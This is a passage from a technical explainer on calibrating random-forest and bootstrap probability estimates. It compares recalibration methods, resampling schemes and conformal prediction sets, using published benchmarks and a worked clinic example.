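The out-of-bag version was more accurate for every calibration method on every data set, even though only about 100 trees voted on each new case. More training data made up for having fewer trees. The forests' raw confidence was on average about 1.5 percentage points below their accuracy. Platt scaling and isotonic regression raised it above their accuracy, but by less with out-of-bag records. In a finer comparison of stated probabilities with observed rates, isotonic regression was clearly worse than no calibration, while Venn-Abers prediction was better.

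Shaker and Hüllermeier repeated the test with more methods on 30 data sets. Out-of-bag records significantly improved the Brier score for Platt scaling, beta calibration, isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction. Expected calibration error improved for isotonic regression and beta calibration but worsened for Platt scaling.

Like the bootstrap itself, out-of-bag calibration needs independent records. With many records from each patient, the map will be too optimistic about new patients.

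### Recalibration against a well-tuned forest

The 30 data sets ranged from 130 to 14,980 records. In each round of cross-validation, Shaker and Hüllermeier used one tenth of the records for testing and, where a method needed it, another tenth for calibration. They repeated the ten rounds five times with different random seeds.

They compared seven corrections with the three uncorrected forests from their simulations: the default one with 100 trees, the large one with 500, and the tuned one, for which they tried 50 random combinations of settings. Besides the four methods already described, the corrections were:

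- Curtailment removes leaves that contain too few training records, so that each probability rests on a minimum number of labels.
- Parameterized probability adjustment moves the winning class's probability p part of the way to 1, giving r + (1 − r)p. With r = 0.2, a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.76. Boström proposed it in 2008 for forests that are too moderate.
- The rank calibrator combines the trees' rankings of the cases and then applies isotonic regression.

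The table gives each method's average rank among the ten, where 1 is best.

| Method | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Large forest | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Tuned forest | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Default forest | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Curtailment | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Parameterized probability adjustment | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Platt scaling | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Beta calibration | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Venn-Abers prediction | 7.7 | 2.7 |
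| Isotonic regression | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Rank calibrator | 9.1 | 5.7 |

The three uncorrected forests had the best Brier scores, although their lead over the next two methods was not statistically significant. Venn-Abers prediction had the lowest expected calibration error, averaging 0.064 against 0.077 for the tuned forest and 0.081 for the default. The tuned forest was in the leading group on both measures, and on accuracy and log loss. Shaker and Hüllermeier conclude that a well-tuned forest matches or beats recalibration.

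Venn-Abers prediction's lead is hard to interpret. Shaker and Hüllermeier warn that expected calibration error tends to favour methods that put most of their predictions into a few bins, and in their simulations Venn-Abers prediction did this more than most methods. They also used 20 bins, which is more than the 13 records in a test fold from the smallest data set.

The design also disadvantaged the more flexible maps. In the simulations, isotonic regression was among the methods that needed the most calibration data, but for the smallest data set it was fitted to only 13 records. Using out-of-bag records would have provided about nine times as many.

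The accuracies suggest that Shaker and Hüllermeier applied most of the maps to the tuned forest. On a data set of scenes, for example, the default forest was right 91 per cent of the time, while the tuned forest and the one with Platt scaling were both right 98 per cent of the time. If so, the comparison mainly shows that recalibration adds little after tuning, and it is weaker evidence of how much recalibration would help someone who uses the default settings.

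Tuning can also make a forest much worse. On a data set of EEG recordings, the tuned forest was right only 72 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the default, and its Brier score was 0.200 instead of 0.068. Platt scaling and isotonic regression only brought the score down to about 0.18. The default has the better average score when this data set is included, but the tuned forest is slightly better without it, at 0.084 against 0.086.

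### More trees and smoother leaves

Training more trees is the simplest remedy. Going from 100 to 500 trees lowered the average Brier score from 0.0856 to 0.0848, which is close to the drop expected from reducing simulation error alone. With B trees, simulation error adds about f(1 − f)/B to the score. The average f(1 − f) was about 0.085, so the 400 extra trees should lower the score by about 0.0007. The gain is tiny but reliable, which explains the larger forest's good average rank. The larger forest took about five times as long to train as the default forest, while tuning took about 600 times as long.

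Smoothing the leaves corrects overly extreme frequencies more directly, but it can overcorrect. If every leaf contains one record, the Laplace correction changes each tree's output from 0 or 1 to 1/3 or 2/3. A frequency f then becomes (1 + f)/3, so 0.9 becomes 0.63, and even a unanimous forest gives only 0.67.

In Shaker and Hüllermeier's tests, the Laplace correction made the Brier score significantly worse for all three forests but improved their expected calibration error. Part of the improvement may come from how that error is measured, because smoothing squeezes the predictions into fewer bins.

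### When recalibration helps most

Other recent comparisons suggest that the benefit depends on how poorly calibrated the original probabilities are. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) tested Venn-Abers prediction on 150 combinations of data sets and cross-validation folds. The method improved poorly calibrated models, but did little for well-calibrated ones or made them worse. Platt scaling and isotonic regression did the most harm to models that were already well calibrated.

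Random forests can be in either group. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports an expected calibration error, averaged over 50 runs, of 0.173 for an uncorrected forest, 0.045 after Platt scaling and 0.034 after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression also lowered the Brier score from 0.066 to 0.029. A score that low is possible only if most cases are nearly certain, so the uncorrected forest's probabilities were probably much too moderate.

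A forest with seven classes was also too moderate. Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, used one to sort people into weight categories from "insufficient" to several grades of obesity. They chose normal weight as the reference class c and corrected the probability xⱼ of every other class j with

ln(gⱼ/g_c) = ln δⱼ + γⱼ ln(xⱼ/x_c),

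where g is the corrected probability. If γⱼ is above 1, the correction moves the two classes' probabilities further apart. Fitted to 396 people whom the forest had not trained on, all six values of γ were between 1.7 and 4.7. On another 132 people, the expected calibration error fell from 0.127 to 0.073. Accuracy rose from 78.8 to 81.1 per cent, a net gain of three people, because a correction with different numbers for each class can change which class wins. With so few test cases, both improvements are uncertain.

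Recalibration is especially useful after someone has deliberately changed the class ratio. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested corrections on five models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company, repeating each test with 15 random seeds. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling both halved the expected calibration error of a balanced random forest, but Platt scaling made a well-calibrated model slightly worse.

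Temperature scaling, a common correction for neural networks, failed on the models with altered class weights. It divides the log odds by a single fitted number, so it can only move probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it, and can't undo a shift in favour of one class.

### Average first, then recalibrate

An analyst could recalibrate each tree before combining them, or combine them and recalibrate the result. The second order is usually better.

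Suppose each tree in a forest is right 75 per cent of the time, whichever class it predicts. A recalibrated tree then gives "ill" a probability of 0.75 if it votes "ill" and 0.25 otherwise. If a share f of the trees vote "ill", the average is 0.25 + 0.5f. When every tree votes "ill", the average is therefore 0.75, even if unanimous votes are right 99 per cent of the time. A map fitted to the vote share after averaging could raise this value to 0.99.

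A map fitted to the average would also correct the combined forecasts of the two calibrated doctors. It would change 0.8 to 0.94 and 0.2 to 0.06, and leave 0.5 unchanged.

According to Shaker and Hüllermeier, recalibrating the trees first sometimes made the final probabilities worse than no recalibration in the two 2021 studies mentioned earlier.

### What a map cannot repair

All the two-class maps described here keep patients in the same order, though they can create ties. If a healthy patient has a higher frequency of "ill" across the replicates than an ill patient, these maps can't reverse their order.

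For example, the linear classifier with a single cut-off has a frequency of "ill" close to 0 for nearly every patient with a reading below 6, although 90 per cent of those below 2 and 10 per cent of those between 2 and 6 are ill. Held-out labels would show that 37 per cent of all patients below 6 are ill, so the map would give each of them a probability of 0.37. That is calibrated and far better than 0, but it is much too low for patients below 2 and much too high for those between 2 and 6.

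Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain this by dividing the Brier score into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Recalibration can reduce only the calibration loss. In their example, half the cases have a label probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, but a model gives every case 0.5. The calibration loss is 0, so recalibration has nothing to correct. The grouping loss is 0.16, out of a total score of 0.25. To reduce it, the model has to use more of the information in the features.

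For the same reason, a map that is correct on average can be wrong for a subgroup. Among patients with a frequency of 0.9, perhaps 80 per cent are ill overall, but 90 per cent of the older patients and 70 per cent of the younger ones are. The clinic could fit a separate map for each age group, but each map would then have fewer labels. An estimated rate of 80 per cent has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 patients and 8 with 25.

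A map also applies only to the population that supplied its labels. Suppose half the patients at a hospital are ill, and a frequency of 0.9 there means an 80 per cent chance of illness. If the hospital then screens a population in which 10 per cent are ill, the same frequency means a chance of about 31 per cent, assuming that ill and healthy patients otherwise look the same as before. The formula for altered class ratios can make this adjustment, but not if the patients or the measurements have changed in other ways. For example, if the ten-patient clinic used a map learned on its old machine, it would take the healthy patient's misleading 0.92 on the new machine as strong evidence of illness.

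Venn-Abers prediction has the same weakness, because its guarantee holds only if the new patient and the calibration records come from the same population. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), which uses the method to predict when drivers will change lanes, acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly apply to its data and keeps the interval only as a rough indication of uncertainty. A narrow interval shows that the calibration set is large enough for one more label to make little difference, but those labels may no longer be relevant.

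## Do other ways of resampling, or prediction sets, do better?

Other ways of resampling can fix particular faults in the frequencies, but the new frequencies still need checking against real outcomes. Prediction sets come with a guarantee of how often they contain the true label, though they do not give the probability of any one class.

### Drawing fewer than n records

The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws m records for each sample, with m much smaller than n. Subsampling does the same without replacement, so no record appears twice in a sample.

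Smaller bootstrap samples help when a result depends on one or two extreme records. Suppose a clinic wants to know how much the lowest reading among its patients would vary between samples. Two fresh samples of patients would almost never have the same lowest reading. But the lowest reading in the clinic's data appears in about 63 per cent of ordinary bootstrap samples, however many records the clinic has. With 50 draws from 1,000 records, it appears in about 5 per cent.

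Bickel, Götze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, simulated lower confidence bounds for a population's minimum that should have been correct 90 per cent of the time. With the ordinary bootstrap, the bounds were correct only 75 per cent of the time for samples of 50, 100 and 400 records. Using resamples of 80 records from the 400 raised this to 86 per cent.

Politis and Romano (1994), in *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, prove that subsampling works under very weak conditions. Essentially, the distribution of the suitably scaled estimate only has to converge as the sample grows. The subsamples must also grow, but more slowly than the data.

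Duplicates cause a similar failure in methods that compare neighbouring records, because two copies of a record become each other's neighbours. *An association measure for mixed-type variables* (2026) compared confidence intervals for a measure closely related to one that uses neighbouring records. With 200 records, the ordinary bootstrap's intervals contained the true value 69 per cent of the time, and intervals from subsamples of 31 records contained it 89 per cent of the time. With 400 records, the ordinary bootstrap did no better, but subsampling improved to 92 per cent.

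The analyst has to choose m without a universal rule. According to Bickel and colleagues, the best m grows in proportion to ∛n for the minimum, but to √n for a test based on a squared mean. They also show that a small m typically uses the data much less efficiently where the ordinary bootstrap already works. Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025), in *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators*, prove that even with smaller resamples, the estimated variance of a median grows without limit if extreme values are common enough.

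### What smaller samples do to the votes

A new patient's nearest neighbour is also an extreme record, since it has the smallest distance. In ordinary bagging it has 63 per cent of the weight. If each replicate instead learns from a random tenth of the records, drawn without replacement, it copies the i-th nearest record when that record is in the subsample and the i − 1 nearer ones are not. With many records, the weight is

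0.1 × 0.9^(i−1).

The first four weights are 0.100, 0.090, 0.081 and 0.073. The squares of all the weights add up to 0.053, so the frequency varies about as much as an equally weighted average of 19 labels, compared with 2.2 labels for the ordinary bootstrap. If the label probability is 0.7 for all the close neighbours, the standard deviation of the frequency falls from 0.31 to about 0.10.

This also removes most of the overstatement for the winning class. In ordinary bagging, the winner's average frequency was 85 per cent, but it was right only 58 per cent of the time. With subsamples of a tenth of the data, its average frequency was about 70 per cent and it was right about 69 per cent of the time.

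When each replicate draws only a tenth of the data, the votes come from less similar patients. The record a replicate copies is on average the tenth nearest, whereas with the ordinary bootstrap it is on average between the nearest and second nearest. In the ten-patient clinic, a tenth of the data is a single record, so every new patient would get a frequency of 0.5.

Subsampling makes the frequency a better estimate of the label probability, but does not make it a confidence level. For example, the majority rule might be trained on 1,000 records, of which 55 per cent are from ill patients. In ordinary bootstrap samples, 99.9 per cent of replicates predict "ill", which is a reasonable confidence level for the claim that most patients in the population are ill. With subsamples of 100 records, the frequency is 85 per cent, and with subsamples of one record it is 55 per cent, which is the label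 probability. The 85 per cent is neither the label probability nor a confidence level for the clinic's full data, because it describes models trained on 100 records and the clinic has 1,000.

Subsampling theory avoids this problem by rescaling the spread of an estimate from m records to n. A vote is only 0 or 1, so it cannot be rescaled directly. The multiscale bootstrap described earlier works around this limit by comparing frequencies at several sample sizes.

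Subsampling makes some other problems worse. If a class has three records, an ordinary bootstrap sample contains none of them 5 per cent of the time, but a subsample of a tenth of the data contains none of them 73 per cent of the time. Subsampling also raises the ratio of features to records. With 500 records and 250 features, a subsample of a tenth has five features for every record.

El Karoui and Purdom expect other versions of the bootstrap to share its problems when there are many features. They also tested the jackknife, which leaves out one record at a time. For least squares with normally distributed features, they prove that the jackknife overestimates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − p/n), which is 2 when there are half as many features as records.

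### Random weights for every record

The Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1981, keeps every record in every replicate but gives the records random weights. The analyst draws a random number for each record from an exponential distribution and divides each number by their total, which gives weights that follow a Dirichlet distribution. The analyst then trains a model on the weighted records.

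Every replicate includes every record, so it can predict even a class with a single record. Jain and Bates chose these weights for their neural networks for this reason. But the weights are so uneven that an average using them is only about as precise as an unweighted average of half the records, as with an ordinary bootstrap sample. This may be why their networks still lost accuracy.

The Bayesian bootstrap, which uses Dirichlet weights, does not correct the narrowness of bootstrap intervals in small samples. With five patients, its variance for a mean is on average 67 per cent of the correct value, compared with 80 per cent for the ordinary bootstrap.

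They also remove the variation between replicates that some methods depend on. The nearest record always has a positive weight, so every replicate of a nearest-neighbour model copies that record's label. In the ten-patient clinic, the frequency of "ill" would rise from 0.68 to 1.

The table compares the three schemes on examples with many records.

| Example | Ordinary bootstrap | Subsamples of a tenth | Dirichlet weights |
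|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 1,000 records, 55% ill: frequency of "ill" | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Nearest neighbour, label probability 0.7: standard deviation of the frequency | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Nearest neighbour, class with three records: highest possible frequency | 0.95 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

### Whole patients and blocks of time

A clinic with 50 records from each of 20 patients can draw 20 patients with replacement and include all of each patient's records. This corrects the standard error, which was five times too small in the earlier example. It also stops the out-of-bag check from testing on patients whose other records were used for training. But the clinic still has only 20 independent units, so the small-sample problems remain.

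For records in time order, the analyst can resample blocks of consecutive records. Longer blocks preserve more of the links between neighbouring records but leave fewer blocks to resample. With 1,000 daily readings, blocks of 50 days preserve most of the links but give only 20 separate blocks, while blocks of five days give 200 but break every fifth link. *Fixed b subsampling and the block bootstrap* proposes a correction that allows for the block length, and its corrected intervals tended to have smaller coverage errors in simulations.

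Subsampling can also use blocks, where each run of consecutive records is one subsample. Politis and Romano later extended the method to series whose variability changes over time.

Resampling whole patients or blocks corrects only for dependence within the data, not for faults that all the replicates share.

### A prediction set from 19 patients

Conformal prediction gives each new patient a set of possible diagnoses and uses labelled records to control how often the set contains the true one. The bootstrap frequency is only a score for ranking the diagnoses here, so it does not have to be a correct probability. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi, 2021) describes how to use it this way.

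Suppose the clinic has 19 diagnosed patients who were not used to train any of the replicates, and it wants its prediction sets to contain the true diagnosis 90 per cent of the time.

1. For each of the 19 patients, find the frequency that the replicates gave to the true diagnosis. In order, these might be 0.08, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83, 0.86, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00.
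2. Multiply the permitted error rate by one more than the number of patients: 0.10 × 20 = 2. The cut-off is therefore the second-lowest frequency, 0.22.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a frequency of at least 0.22.

If a patient's frequencies are 0.95 for "ill" and 0.05 for "healthy", the prediction set contains only "ill". If they are 0.70 and 0.30, the set contains both labels.

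The guarantee assumes that the 20 patients are exchangeable, so the frequency of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The set leaves out that diagnosis only if its frequency is the lowest or second lowest, which happens 2 times in 20. Ties can only make the set more likely to include it.

For a 95 per cent target, the cut-off would be the lowest frequency, 0.08. A 99 per cent target needs at least 99 labelled patients, because with fewer the set has to include every diagnosis.

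A similar ranking argument applies to the number of replicates in an ordinary bootstrap interval. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) explains that 19 replicates are enough to give a one-sided 95 per cent limit the right coverage in large samples. This coverage is an average over random draws of the replicates, so a limit from a single run can still be imprecise.

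Overconfident frequencies make the sets uninformative but do not break the guarantee. The majority rule with 1,000 records gives "healthy" a frequency of 0.001, yet 45 per cent of patients are healthy. At least two of 19 patients will almost certainly be healthy, so the cut-off is 0.001 and every set contains both diagnoses.

With more than two classes, a prediction set can exclude some classes and still contain several. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) gives an example of a random forest that used height and weight to predict people's gender and whether they were overweight. With a target of 95 per cent, the cut-off was 0.174. For one woman, the forest gave 0.625 to "overweight woman" and 0.264 to "normal-weight woman". Both scores were above the cut-off, so her set contained both classes.

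### Prediction intervals from out-of-bag records

The original version of conformal prediction needs no separate calibration patients, but it retrains the model for each new patient, once for every combination of possible diagnosis and left-out training record. With 1,000 records, two diagnoses and 100 replicates, it trains about 200,000 models per patient. Cherubin and colleagues found a way to save about 37 per cent of this work, which still leaves about 126,000 models.

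The jackknife+-after-bootstrap needs no extra models, because it reuses the out-of-bag records. Kim, Xu and Barber (2020) developed it in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, mainly for predicting numbers, such as a hormone level.

1. Train the replicates on bootstrap samples as usual.
2. For each training record, average the predictions of the replicates that did not train on it. The record's error is the distance between this average and its true value.
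3. For a new patient, average the predictions of the same group of replicates, then subtract and add that record's error. Each training record therefore gives one low value and one high value.
4. For a 90 per cent target, cut off roughly the lowest tenth of the low values and the highest tenth of the high values. The interval runs between the two cut-offs.

Kim and colleagues prove that an interval with a target of 1 − α contains the true value at least 1 − 2α of the time, for any data distribution and any learning method. With a 90 per cent target, coverage is therefore guaranteed to be only at least 80 per cent. The proof requires the number of replicates to be random because a new patient is missing from every bootstrap sample, while a training record is missing from only some. A random number of replicates restores the symmetry between them.

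In practice, coverage is usually much closer to the target. Kim and colleagues tested the method with linear models, random forests and neural networks on crime rates, blog comments and use of medical services, with only 40 training records each time. Coverage was close to 90 per cent. With full-sized bootstrap samples, the method needed about 55 models on average, while training a separate ensemble for each left-out record would have taken 800. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), which introduced the method that Kim and colleagues adapted, also expects coverage near the target in practice, but proves that much worse cases exist.

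The method also works with other scores, so the clinic can use it for diagnoses. To decide whether "ill" belongs in a new patient's set, the clinic takes, for each training record, the replicates that did not train on that record. It compares how often they predict "ill" for the new patient with how often they predict the record's true diagnosis for that record. With 19 records and a 90 per cent target, it excludes "ill" if the new patient's frequency is lower in at least 18 of the 19 comparisons. Each comparison is fair because the same replicates classify both patients.

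When the records come in groups, the clinic should leave out whole groups here too. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) extends the jackknife+ in this way.

### Using the spread as a guide

Bootstrap replicates can also help decide which patients need wider intervals. In *PCS-UQ*, Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) first discard learning methods that predict poorly, then train the rest on bootstrap samples. For each patient, they start with an interval that covers most of the replicates' predictions. They then stretch all the intervals by the same factor, chosen so that the intervals contain the true values of enough out-of-bag records.

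With a factor of 2, an interval from 4 to 6 around a median of 5 becomes 3 to 7, and one from 4.9 to 5.1 becomes 4.8 to 5.2. The labels determine the overall scale of the intervals, while their relative widths still depend on how much the replicates disagree. If the replicates all agree on a wrong value, the interval has zero width, so stretching it does not help.

On 17 data sets with numerical outcomes, this method reached its target coverage with intervals as short as those of the best standard conformal methods, or shorter. On six classification data sets, its prediction sets were about 20 per cent smaller. Agarwal and colleagues chose the competing methods by their results on the test data, which favoured the competitors. However, their formal guarantee applies to a slightly modified version of the method.

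The choice of model affects the width of the intervals more than their coverage. *pyconformal* (2026) reports that on four data sets, intervals from a boosted model were 4 to 27 per cent narrower than those from a random forest, with coverage between 89.4 and 90.5 per cent. The forest did better on a small data set with 221 training records.

*Conf-Gen* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the trees of a forest. It selects a set of trees and guarantees, at a chosen rate, that at least a certain number of them predict the correct class, rather than guaranteeing that a set of classes contains the correct one.

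### What 90 per cent coverage leaves open

The guarantee is an average over all patients. If 900 of 1,000 patients are easy to diagnose and 100 are hard, sets that contain the true diagnosis for 94 per cent of the easy patients and 54 per cent of the hard ones still have 90 per cent coverage overall. Agarwal and colleagues found that standard conformal methods did not consistently reach their target coverage within subgroups, and that their own method did so more reliably.

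It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 patients and no ties, the true coverage of the clinic's sets has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and about 8 per cent of clinics would get a cut-off with coverage below 80 per cent. With 999 patients, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

A set containing only "ill" also does not mean that the patient has a 90 per cent chance of being ill. When there are only two possible diagnoses, a set with both is always right. If 60 per cent of patients get such a set, overall coverage reaches 90 per cent even if the single-diagnosis sets are right only 75 per cent of the time. A doctor who needs the probability of illness would have to calibrate the frequencies or use a method such as Venn-Abers prediction.

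The guarantee also requires exchangeable records, so it can fail when the patients or the measurements change. On the clinic's old machine, the healthy patient with a reading of 3.9 had a frequency of 0.24 for "ill", so with a cut-off of 0.22 the set would contain both diagnoses. On the new machine, the frequency of "healthy" falls to 0.08, so the set contains only "ill", which is wrong.
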